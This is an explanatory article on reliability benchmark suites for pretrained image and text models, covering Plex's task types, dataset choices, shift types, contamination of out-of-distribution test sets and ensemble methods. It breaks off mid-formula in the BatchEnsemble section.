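# Reliability benchmark suites for large pretrained vision and language models

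## What a reliability benchmark suite tests

A reliability benchmark suite is a fixed collection of datasets, tasks and metrics that researchers run on every model they compare. It measures whether a model's probabilities can be trusted, whether the model still performs well when the data change, and how well it learns from a few labelled examples. The models are large image or text networks that one organisation trains on a vast body of data and many others adapt to their own purposes. Those adapting a model usually know how accurate it is on test data that resemble its training data, but little else about it.

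A classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, must label a coyote as one of the two. It may well return "dog" with a probability of 95%, and a perfect score on cats and dogs would not have revealed this problem to its user.

### From picture to probability

Engineers first pretrain a network on a very large and varied dataset, before anyone has settled on a particular use for it. Most of this network is the backbone, which turns an image or text into a vector of numbers called its features. To make a cat-and-dog classifier, engineers add a head, a small final layer that turns the features into one score per class, and train again on labelled pictures of cats and dogs (the downstream dataset). This second round is called fine-tuning if it changes all or most of the pretrained weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. If it fits only a new head and leaves the backbone's weights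 unchanged, the backbone is frozen.

The head's raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 4 for dog and 1 for cat give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, here 0.95. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −4 and −7 give the same confidence. The probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training set, so the model can't assign any probability to "neither".

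A coyote has many of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so a network trained on those two animals can represent it much as it represents a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel even an airplane if the picture contains the features the network uses to tell the two animals apart, whether or not a person can see the resemblance. They also trained a small network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between features ranked a random dog as stranger than a random picture from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This error is easy to produce with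 only three training classes, and larger networks with broader pretraining do better, but in the same study scale reduced the error slowly and did not eliminate it.

### Four ways for data to change

The coyote is one of several kinds of surprise. In July 2022, *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Google and the University of Oxford, presented a full public suite that covers them. It has ten types of task over 40 datasets, and the paper also introduced a family of models built to do well on them. The models are now outdated, but the design of the tests is still instructive. Its illustration of changing data uses dogs throughout. Suppose that the training set holds ordinary photographs of dogs.

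Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. If the new input is a drawing of a dog, for example, a good model should still answer "dog".

Semantic shift occurs when an input, such as the coyote, belongs to no class in the training set. Every available answer is then wrong, and a good model should give some signal of that. "Unknown" here means absent from the downstream labels, so the backbone may still have processed many images of coyotes during pretraining.

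Subpopulation shift occurs when, for example, a model trained to recognize dogs is tested only on terriers. Some terriers may have appeared in training, but a model can do poorly on a rare breed even when its average over all breeds is good.

Label uncertainty differs from the other types of shifted data because the difficulty lies in the label. Human raters disagree about an ambiguous picture, and a good model's probabilities should roughly match the distribution of their votes. *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022), a plain-language account of the project, lists label uncertainty as a fourth type of shifted data, partly for convenience. According to the longer paper, training sets can also contain disagreement, but collecting many ratings per picture costs money, so the team used such data only for evaluation.

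Photographs with two defensible labels and photographs with none need separate tests because both can produce flat probabilities, so low confidence doesn't distinguish them. Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could do so, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared ImageNet pictures to which human annotators had given more than one label with pictures of unknown classes. Given one picture of each kind, the scores ranked the two correctly only about 60% of the time.

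Researchers also disagree about what a model should do with covariate-shifted inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objected that detection benchmarks either omitted such inputs or counted them as unknown, although generalizing beyond the training data is the main goal of machine learning. When its benchmark included them as familiar classes, leading detectors did much worse. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) likewise reported that all the detectors it examined reacted to corrupted pictures of known classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), by contrast, argues that some covariate shifts make the input unusable for the task, and that a system should then discard the prediction. It describes a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary. This seems right, so whoever builds a suite has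 to choose a boundary and state it. Plex allows for both responses by scoring accuracy on changed images and, on some of them, also measuring what happens when the model may defer.

### Reliability as a joint demand

Tran and colleagues call a model reliable if it predicts well and also performs consistently well over many decision-making tasks. They took the word from reliability engineering, the discipline that deals with risk assessment, testability and fault tolerance. Their tasks fall into three areas:

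- Uncertainty: the model's probabilities should show when to trust a prediction, so that a doubtful case can go to a human expert.
- Robust generalization: accuracy and the quality of the probabilities should hold up on new data, including data from a different source than the training set.
- Adaptation: the model should improve quickly on new data and need few labels to do so.

A reliable model, on this definition, does well in all of these areas at once and "out-of-the-box", with no customization for individual tasks. Engineers still fine-tune the model separately on each downstream dataset, but the definition rules out using one version of the model for spotting coyotes and another for estimating confidence, or a new scoring method for every test. Nearly every task uses the same predicted probabilities, though one test of unknown-class detection uses distances between features instead.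 There are two general models, one for images and one for text, with somewhat different additions to each.

Tran and colleagues wanted to test everything together because earlier research had stayed in narrow settings. Much of it measured accuracy and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its observed rate of correct answers) on ImageNet and artificially corrupted copies of it. Other work produced methods that were better at detecting unknown classes, but "often at the expense of other downstream tasks". Nobody knew how far progress on one of these tasks carried over to the rest.

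Measuring accuracy alone can miss a loss of calibration. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, tend to improve calibration, as does Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that using both improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Each technique makes a network less confident, which helps while the network is overconfident, but together they pushed confidence below accuracy. The harm was clear on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but slight on ImageNet, where average calibration error rose from 2.0% to 2.1% while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Applying Mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident reduced the ImageNet calibration error to 1.5% and kept nearly all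 of the added accuracy.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared leading detectors of unknown classes with a baseline that had no special training for detection. The detectors were better at spotting unknown classes, but all the existing ones tested classified covariate-shifted images less accurately than the baseline, and some lost about 15% in accuracy under even slight noise. This happens because many of these methods show the network unrelated pictures during training and push it to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes, which also flattens its probabilities on noisy pictures of those classes. The paper also proves that, for detectors that rely on the highest softmax probability, flatter probabilities on unknown classes raise the model's minimum possible error on covariate-shifted inputs, unless the two kinds of input are very dissimilar.

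Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Training with outliers improved detection on most benchmarks for new classes but lowered accuracy on changed inputs by more than 10%.

Both findings concern methods that change how a model is trained. A detector that only reads a trained model's outputs cannot change the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report a training method that avoids the loss of accuracy, so better detection probably does not require it. But a benchmark that scored only detection would have ranked the networks that lost accuracy as improvements.

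### Where the design came from

The idea of a broad suite came from language research. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine English-language tasks, from judging grammar to deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked systems by their average score. Some tasks had nearly 400,000 training examples and one had 634. The small training sets were deliberate, because they favour models that carry knowledge over from one task to another. Tran and colleagues modelled their approach on GLUE because, they say, testing on many tasks had encouraged general-purpose techniques.

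The interest in probabilities under changed data also comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). In it, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, using images, text and online advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and tested unknown classes with a different dataset. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that rescales the logits using held-out data, gave good calibration on unshifted images but progressively worse calibration as the distortion grew, so good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, most methods were highly confident about images that contained no digit. Ensembles held up best overall on the distorted images, and an ensemble of five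 networks gave most of the benefit. The study did not test how models learn from few labels.

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) supplied the shared code. The team worried that papers often compared new methods with badly tuned older ones, and that retrospective studies kept finding that a simpler baseline performed best. They defined a benchmark as a base model, a training dataset and a set of evaluation metrics, and released 83 tuned baselines covering 19 methods on nine tasks. The Plex team built on this library and added its own code to it.

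### The pipeline and the ten task types

Plex runs in three steps. Engineers pretrain a model on a large, diverse dataset; they adapt it to a downstream dataset, usually by fine-tuning; and they evaluate the result on in-distribution data, meaning test data from the same source as the downstream training set, and on shifted data. One adapted model can serve many tests. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet, for instance, faces the ordinary test images, seven further sets with changed inputs, a set of scenes from unknown classes and a set with the votes of several raters. Of the 40 datasets, 14 serve for adaptation and 26 only for evaluation under shift. (An earlier workshop abstract, *Plex*, counted 36 in all.)

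The table gives the ten task types of Tran and colleagues and shows whether the backbone's weights change for the downstream task.

| Area | Task type | What it measures | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers | Fine-tuned |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | Performance when the model may decline or pass on its least certain inputs | Fine-tuned |
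| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | Detection of inputs that belong to none of the training classes | Fine-tuned |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Closeness of the model's probabilities to the spread of human raters' labels | Fine-tuned |
| Robust generalization | In-distribution generalization | Accuracy and quality of probabilities on data from the training source | Fine-tuned |
| Robust generalization | Covariate shift | The same measures on changed inputs with unchanged classes | Fine-tuned |
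| Robust generalization | Subpopulation shift | Performance on groups that were rare or unseen in training | Fine-tuned |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Accuracy for a given number of labels when the model's uncertainty decides which examples people label | Fine-tuned in each round |
| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | Accuracy after training on 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples per class | Frozen, with one fine-tuned comparison |
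| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | Calibration and unknown-class detection with few examples or no further training | Frozen |

Plex mostly fine-tunes the whole model. It freezes the backbone only when fitting a simple classifier to its features from a handful of examples, or when comparing features directly to detect unknown classes without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, training only a new head on the frozen backbone was more accurate with one example per class, but training all the weights was 2 to 3% better with five or more. A good Plex result is therefore mostly evidence about a pretrained model together with its fine-tuning, and is less useful to someone who plans to keep the backbone frozen.

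Coverage is also uneven between images and text. Tran and colleagues ran the adaptation tasks only on their vision models, so they did not test the language model in all three areas.

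## Choosing the datasets

A suite builder first picks the datasets the models will train on, then pairs each with test sets that differ from it in a known way. Both choices depend on the backbone's pretraining data, because results on familiar data are weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar data.

### Training sets near to and far from the pretraining data

Tran and colleagues chose 11 image datasets to cover ordinary web pictures, specialized pictures that are probably rare or absent in a large model's pretraining data, and training sets of very different sizes. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet show everyday objects and animals and resemble the pretraining data. For the Plex models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the overlap is direct because ImageNet-21K contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. RETINA, a set of eye scans, differs greatly from the pretraining data. The other seven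 datasets have between 1,880 and 8,144 training examples each and cover textures, aerial views, mixed objects, pet breeds, colorectal cancer tissue, bird species and car models.

The three text datasets are MNLI, WikipediaTalk and NaLUE. MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from fiction, government reports, magazines and other genres, and the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. WikipediaTalk has about 200,000 comments between Wikipedia editors, which the model classifies as toxic or non-toxic. NaLUE consists of requests to chatbots.

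A dataset's distance from the pretraining data seems to affect results more than its size does. When Tran and colleagues averaged their largest vision model's results by dataset, they found no clear relation to training set size, which ranged up to ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. The weaker results came from datasets of aerial views, tissue and pet breeds. Their largest pretraining set, Google's internal collection of web images called JFT, has many pets but lacks most of the breeds in the pet dataset. On RETINA, the pretrained models did no better than an older type of network trained from scratch on the scans, which a suite made only of web pictures would not have shown.

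### A shifted test set for each property

The table combines Tran and colleagues' two tables of shifted test sets. The seven small image datasets have no shifted test sets and are used for learning from few labels.

| Training set | Covariate shift | Semantic shift | Subpopulation shift | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, SVHN | SP-CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10H |
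| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SP-CIFAR-100 | – |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ObjectNet, YTBB Robust | Places365 | – | ImageNet ReaL-H |
| RETINA | Country split | Severity split | – | – |
| MNLI | MNLI-mismatched | – | HANS | – |
| WikipediaTalk | CivilComments | – | CivilCommentsIdentity | – |
| NaLUE | – | Standard-OOS, Near-OOS | NaLUE-tail | – |

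The suffix -C marks artificially corrupted copies of a dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and SP divides the CIFAR test pictures into groups with similar content. CIFAR-10H adds an average of more than 50 human labels to each test picture. For text, MNLI-mismatched draws on five genres absent from the training data, and HANS contains sentence pairs generated from templates to make superficial cues unreliable. CivilComments has a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites, and its Identity subset contains those that mention social identities such as religion.

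The image rows have 20 entries but only 19 different sets, because SVHN appears twice. The text rows add seven, for a total of 26 shifted sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 serve as both training and shifted sets, since each supplies the other's unknown classes. Tran and colleagues class that pairing as "near" and SVHN as "far". The near pairing is harder because both datasets consist of similar web pictures, so a detector can't rely only on differences in the kind of image.

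Ten of the 28 cells are empty. Some are empty because of the task. WikipediaTalk, for example, cannot have an unknown class because a comment is either toxic or not. Others are empty because the study measured label uncertainty on only two image datasets and no text datasets. The choice of column for a dataset is also partly a matter of judgement. Tran and colleagues put MNLI-mismatched under covariate shift in their table but label it a subpopulation shift in another list in the same paper.

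Builders can also use a network to measure a test set's distance from the training data, though this introduces its own errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) grouped unknown-class test sets by this distance, using the features of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained to match pictures with captions. The paper warns that CLIP is poor at telling car models or aircraft variants apart, and that its features for scratched industrial parts can be close to those for clean ones. A set that CLIP places near the training data can also be easy for the classifier under test. Three CLIP encoders ranked the datasets in the same order, but they may share weaknesses. As a more direct check, the paper suggests grouping the sets by how well detectors perform on other, held-out models.

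### Two splits of eye scans

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built RETINA from two public collections of retina photographs. Medical experts had graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness, as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, the most advanced form). The benchmark reduces these grades to two classes, counting grades 2 to 4 as sight-threatening, the level at which international guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist.

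In the country split, a model trains on 35,126 scans from the United States and is tested on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The Indian scans are noisier and come from different patients and equipment. This shift is realistic, but because these differences occur together, a drop in accuracy can't be traced to any one of them.

The severity split uses only the American scans. Band and colleagues train the model on 33,545 scans with grades 0 to 2, then test it on 40,727 others with those grades and on 3,524 with grades 3 or 4 (1,581 from the original training set and 1,943 from the original test set). Severe cases are rare, so a model used in practice may have trained on few of them, and some show signs that milder cases lack, such as bleeding inside the eye. The team expects a good model to classify most severe scans correctly but with more uncertainty.

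Tran and colleagues describe the split differently: the training scans are mild at worst, and the shifted scans are moderate or worse. Under the yes-or-no labels, that training set would contain no positive examples, so the model could not learn the task. The split that Band and colleagues describe is therefore more likely the one in use.

The severity split also fits poorly in the column for semantic shift. The model has already learned the label "sight-threatening" from moderate cases, and that label is correct for every severe scan, whereas every available answer is wrong for a truly unknown class. Tran and colleagues report accuracy on the split, although they note elsewhere that the accuracy of ordinary classifiers can't be measured under semantic shift. Because every shifted scan is positive, a model that called all scans sight-threatening would score 100%, so accuracy on this split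 is only meaningful alongside the same model's accuracy on ordinary scans.

### Chatbot requests with a three-part answer

Tran and colleagues found no large dataset for testing a model's uncertainty about what chatbot users want, so they merged three existing collections (CLINC150, Banks77 and HWU64) and relabelled them under one scheme. The combined dataset, NaLUE, has over 50,000 utterances in 18 broad sectors, 77 domains and about 260 intents. The model answers with three tokens, one each for the sector, domain and intent. For "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats", the correct answer is FoodDelivery, Uber, Order.

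For subpopulation shift, the team set aside the utterances from 28 infrequent intents as NaLUE-tail. These intents are rare but not unknown.

Two more sets contain requests outside the chatbot's scope. Standard-OOS comes from the out-of-scope part of CLINC150 and shares no sector, domain or intent with NaLUE. For Near-OOS, the team sampled 20% of the intents in each known domain and treated them as unknown. These requests can name a familiar sector and company but ask for something the chatbot does not support. An input counts as unknown if any of its three tokens is unknown, so a model must detect an unknown intent even when it recognizes the sector and domain.

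### Rater votes and a substitute for them

CIFAR-10H already included human votes, but the Plex models exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it barely distinguishes them. Tran and colleagues therefore built ImageNet ReaL-H from the raw data of ImageNet ReaL, a project that collected new human ratings for ImageNet's test images. They averaged each image's votes into a probability distribution over the classes.

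ImageNet ReaL did not send a picture to raters if a group of machine-learning models all agreed with its original label. ReaL-H gives the original labels of these pictures a probability of 1, as though every rater had chosen them. This sets the measured disagreement to zero by assumption, so the dataset's average is too low if raters would have disagreed about any of these pictures. Agreement among models is weak evidence of agreement among people, since models trained on similar labels may reproduce the habits of the people who assigned them.

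The substitution also changes which predictions score best. The suite compares the distribution of votes p with the model's probabilities q using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k), which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If p assigns probability 1 to a single label y, the divergence reduces to the ordinary logarithmic loss, −ln q_y, which is lowest when the model also gives y a probability of 1.

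Suppose raters would have split 70 to 30 on a picture that they never received. A model that reports 0.7 and 0.3 should get a divergence of 0 but gets 0.36. A model that reports 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.01, although its divergence from the raters' votes would have been 0.78. The overconfident model scores better on pictures like this, so a builder who uses ReaL-H should report results on the pictures with real votes separately.

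### GLUE-X, a suite for changed text

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, the 2018 language suite, and adds 13 test datasets from other sources. A model trained on GLUE's sentiment data, for example, is tested on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Two paraphrase datasets serve as each other's shifted test set, much like the two CIFAR datasets. Each test set had to have the same types of label as its training set, so the team converted labels where necessary, for instance by rounding similarity scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4. GLUE-X therefore covers changed inputs but has no unknown classes and no test of label uncertainty, and its headline scores measure whether answers are correct, not how good the predicted probabilities are.

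The team fine-tuned 19 models, all now old, and tested GPT-3 with examples in its prompt (the total is 21 models according to the abstract). Scores on the new test sets were on average 20.05% lower, in relative terms, than on the original data. The best model, ELECTRA-large, dropped from 89.2% to 74.6%. Human annotators, given instructions and a few examples from the original source, scored 81.3% on samples of 1,000 items per dataset. More than 20 single models had beaten the human baseline on GLUE itself, so the new test sets revealed a gap between models and humans that the original ones no longer showed. Architecture affected the results more than parameter count did, and no backbone was clearly best on every task.

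Very large test sets also take a lot of compute. In this comparison, the Amazon set alone has 4 million reviews, and testing T5-large took 420 GPU-hours, on top of 792 for training. A random sample of 10,000 of those reviews would estimate the model's accuracy on the set with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

### Saturation

A dataset is saturated when all the models worth comparing score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them reliably. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. At 99% accuracy the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so two models at 99.1% and 99.2% differ by ten images and could easily swap ranks on a new sample.

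A dataset may be too easy to separate models on one property but still separate them on another. Detection of unknown inputs is often scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector ranks a random unknown input as stranger than a random known one (0.5 is chance). With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, the baseline model in Plex already reached 0.996 without the paper's extensions. CIFAR-10's corrupted copies may still separate models whose ordinary accuracy is indistinguishable.

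Harder data does not always change how methods rank. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-X, a test of unknown classes, and on a version of it with covariate shift. Every detector did significantly worse on the shifted images, but the two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The harder set was therefore much more useful for deciding whether to trust any of the detectors than for choosing among them.

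### Known classes among the unknown

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked at 400 random pictures from each of 12 test sets that researchers were using as unknown classes for ImageNet. They counted how many contained an ImageNet class after all:

| Test set | Pictures with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (50 categories) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
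| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, four categories removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors are categorical, meaning that the whole category belongs to a known class. For example, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Others are incidental, such as a picture in the category "striped" that shows a zebra. Comparing lists of class names can catch only the categorical errors.

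Contamination lowers the score of a good detector, because the detector correctly treats a picture of a known class as familiar and the benchmark counts this as a mistake. If a share c of the "unknown" pictures shows known classes, and a detector ranks them exactly like ordinary known pictures, its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − c/2 even if it is otherwise perfect. When c is 40%, the limit is 0.8. The error also favours weaker models. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a strong network was penalized for high confidence after it recognized a pole beside a desert road, while a weaker network scored better because it missed the pole and had low confidence. After the team removed such pictures, the rate at which detectors accepted unknown inputs fell by more than 50% in some cases.

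Plex's only unknown-class set for ImageNet is Places365. The 59.5% figure applies to a 50-category subset of Places365 and may not hold for the full collection. But researchers had picked those categories because they seemed absent from ImageNet, so there is no reason to expect the other categories to overlap less with ImageNet.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them what to look for, and dropped the ambiguous ones. They argue that no program could have done this, since it would already have to solve the problem the dataset tests. They also supply simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames, because a broken camera can produce them and some detectors that do well on photographs fail to reject any of them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable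 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger alternative, ImageNet-OOD, as manually curated, with 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

The same mistake can enter through the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that flags inputs far from the training data. On scanned documents, it got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The "unknown" class was memos, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and refitted everything, the AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911.

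Balachandran proposes a test for this leak that needs no retraining of the backbone. A simple classifier is trained on the true labels to separate the suspect class from the rest. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector without those labels stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the class has probably leaked. In controlled trials the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to real difficulty rather than a leak. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the trials were not independent of one another. But the underlying check is easy to run, and it matters for any set made like Near-OOS, where the held-out intents must also be absent from the training data.

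### Wrong labels

Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of RETINA's labels are incorrect. If 2% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 98%, and if it is also certain of its answers, it looks overconfident by two percentage points. Differences between the highest-scoring models may then reflect how well they reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

Label errors tend to show up where several strong models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the label, so people should check those items first. This check misses label errors that the models also make. ImageNet ReaL has the same gap, because its raters saw only the images where at least one model disagreed with the label.

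Several votes per item help to separate labeling mistakes from hard cases. If nearly all raters agree on a different label, the original is probably wrong, while scattered votes suggest that the picture has more than one defensible answer. Whether to keep these ambiguous pictures depends on the property under test. NINCO is better without them, but a test of label uncertainty consists mostly of them.

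### Test pictures and classes already seen in pretraining

Web-scale pretraining data can contain test images. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for them across 20 splits of seven datasets, including LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. They used CLIP features to find each test image's nearest neighbours, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 as identical and one between 0.95 and 0.98 as nearly identical. Every benchmark they analysed had some images in the pretraining sets. Identical copies mostly made up less than 3% of a test set, near-identical copies up to 7%, and the two together up to 10%.

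The true rates may be higher. When Ramos and colleagues cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures, they detected only 16% of the altered copies at a threshold of 0.95, with almost no false alarms. Earlier checks used other methods, and their results varied widely. OpenAI reported overlaps of up to 21.5% for CLIP, while OpenCLIP's developers, who built an open reproduction of CLIP, estimated 1 to 5% for LAION-400M.

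Ramos and colleagues found that these copies strongly affected evaluation scores, usually raising them but sometimes lowering them when the training label differed from the test label. By contrast, *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports that overlapping pictures had almost no effect. A copy-detection model proposed 1,195 candidate pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 overlapping pictures among 25,417, or 0.06%. Removing them changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 percentage points for each of three models.

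The two results are compatible. If a share s of the test items overlaps with the pretraining data, the full score differs from the clean score by s times the gap in accuracy between overlapping and clean items, and so by at most s. An overlap of 0.06% can therefore change an average by at most 0.06 points, while an overlap of 10% could add up to ten points, enough to reverse many comparisons between models with different pretraining data. Outsiders can't measure the overlap for JFT because it is not public.

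It is harder to ensure that a pretrained model hasn't seen the classes in a test set than that it hasn't seen the images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) argues that the usual "unknown" test sets show common objects and so inevitably overlap with what CLIP learned in pretraining. It recommends specialized material such as pathology slides or satellite images. But if the known classes are everyday objects, a detector could succeed on pathology slides just because they look different. Training on some tissue types and holding out others would be a better test.

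It is also unclear how much familiar classes distort the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K particularly helped with the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference. Those classifiers were later fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its labels still determined which classes counted as unknown. The boundary between known and unknown classes is less clear for vision-language models used without fine-tuning. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that such models undermine the assumption that this boundary is fixed in advance. It tested 37 vision-language models and variants on concepts and found widespread recognition failures, so web-scale pretraining has not made everything familiar. Benchmark builders can therefore still find unfamiliar material for these models, but they have to show by testing that it is unfamiliar.

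### A checklist for accepting a dataset

1. State which property the set tests and whether a correct answer exists among the training labels. If one does, measure accuracy and the quality of the probabilities; if not, measure detection.
2. Record how the set differs from the training data, and how the training data differ from the pretraining data. Where several things change at once, as in RETINA's country split, don't attribute the result to one of them.
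3. Score a constant answer first. About 10% of WikipediaTalk comments are toxic, so a model that always answers "non-toxic" with 90% confidence is 90% accurate and has almost no calibration error.
4. Run a weak and a strong model. If the gap between them is no larger than the sampling error, find a harder set.
5. For unknown classes, inspect at least 400 random items, including the backgrounds. This gives the share of known classes to within about five percentage points. If it is more than a few percent, clean the whole set by hand.
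6. Confirm that held-out classes are absent from the downstream training data and from the data used to fit the detector. Treat an AUROC below 0.5 as a sign of a faulty split until someone has checked.
7. Have people review the items on which strong models confidently contradict the label.
8. Keep individual rater votes, and mark every item whose votes are assumed.
9. Search the pretraining data for identical and near-identical items and report scores with and without them. If the data are private, say so and add test items collected after the model's pretraining ended.

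## Preparing the model: freezing, fine-tuning and lightweight extensions

After choosing the datasets, the suite builder has to decide how much of each pretrained model to change before testing it. Further training often raises the scores, but it also makes them depend less on the pretrained model and more on the added training.

### Four levels of cost

The table lists the options from least to most compute-intensive. The counts assume that the largest vision model in Plex is being adapted to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This model has about 325 million weights and turns each picture into 1,024 features.

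| Preparation | Weights trained | What a difference between two pretrained models reflects |
|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen backbone | About 1 million | How much a simple classifier can read from the pretrained features |
| A few weights added inside the backbone | Thousands to a few million | Mostly the pretrained features, slightly reshaped for the task |
| Full fine-tuning | 325 million | How good a starting point each model is for one training recipe |
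| Several full models | 325 million per member | How well the whole procedure works, including variation between training runs |

A frozen backbone gives the clearest evidence about pretraining. If two backbones get the same type of head, trained in the same way on the same examples, any difference in their scores beyond sampling error comes from their features. A poor score doesn't prove that the features lack the needed information, since a more flexible head might extract it. The head itself can also make the probabilities unreliable, for example by becoming overconfident on a small training set.

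Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to add a few weights to a model. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a layer of 1,024 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Engineers then train 40,960 new weights instead of the original 4.2 million.

A model's reliability after full fine-tuning depends on both the pretrained model and the training recipe. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the same BERT language model with five loss functions (the formulas that training minimizes) and found that its calibration varied with the choice of loss. Focal loss, which puts more weight on the examples a model gets wrong, was competitive on all three tasks, on both familiar and new text. A benchmark suite therefore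 needs to fine-tune all its pretrained models with the same loss and equal tuning effort, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in recipe.

Averaging several full models reduces some of the random variation that comes from a single training run. But models that all start from the same set of pretrained weights also share its weaknesses.

Whichever preparation the builder chooses, the suite should include a baseline without the extension, prepared with the same recipe. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a good score came from the extension or from the pretrained model.

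### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Many cheap extensions imitate a deep ensemble. This is a set of M networks with the same architecture that engineers train separately from different random starting points. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y|x, θ_m)

Here θ_m stands for the weights of member m. An ensemble is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose three members give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for an odd picture. The average is 0.75, so their disagreement has lowered the confidence. But if all three give "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a coyote, the average is still 0.95.

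A deep ensemble of M networks needs M rounds of training, M sets of stored weights and M passes for every input. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and storage. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen internal values of a network to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off for testing. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input several times and averages the results. It still needs several passes, and its "members" are only variations on one trained network.

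### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble gives each member its own weights but stores most of them only once. As Tran and colleagues describe it, member i has the weight matrix

W_i = W_0 ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

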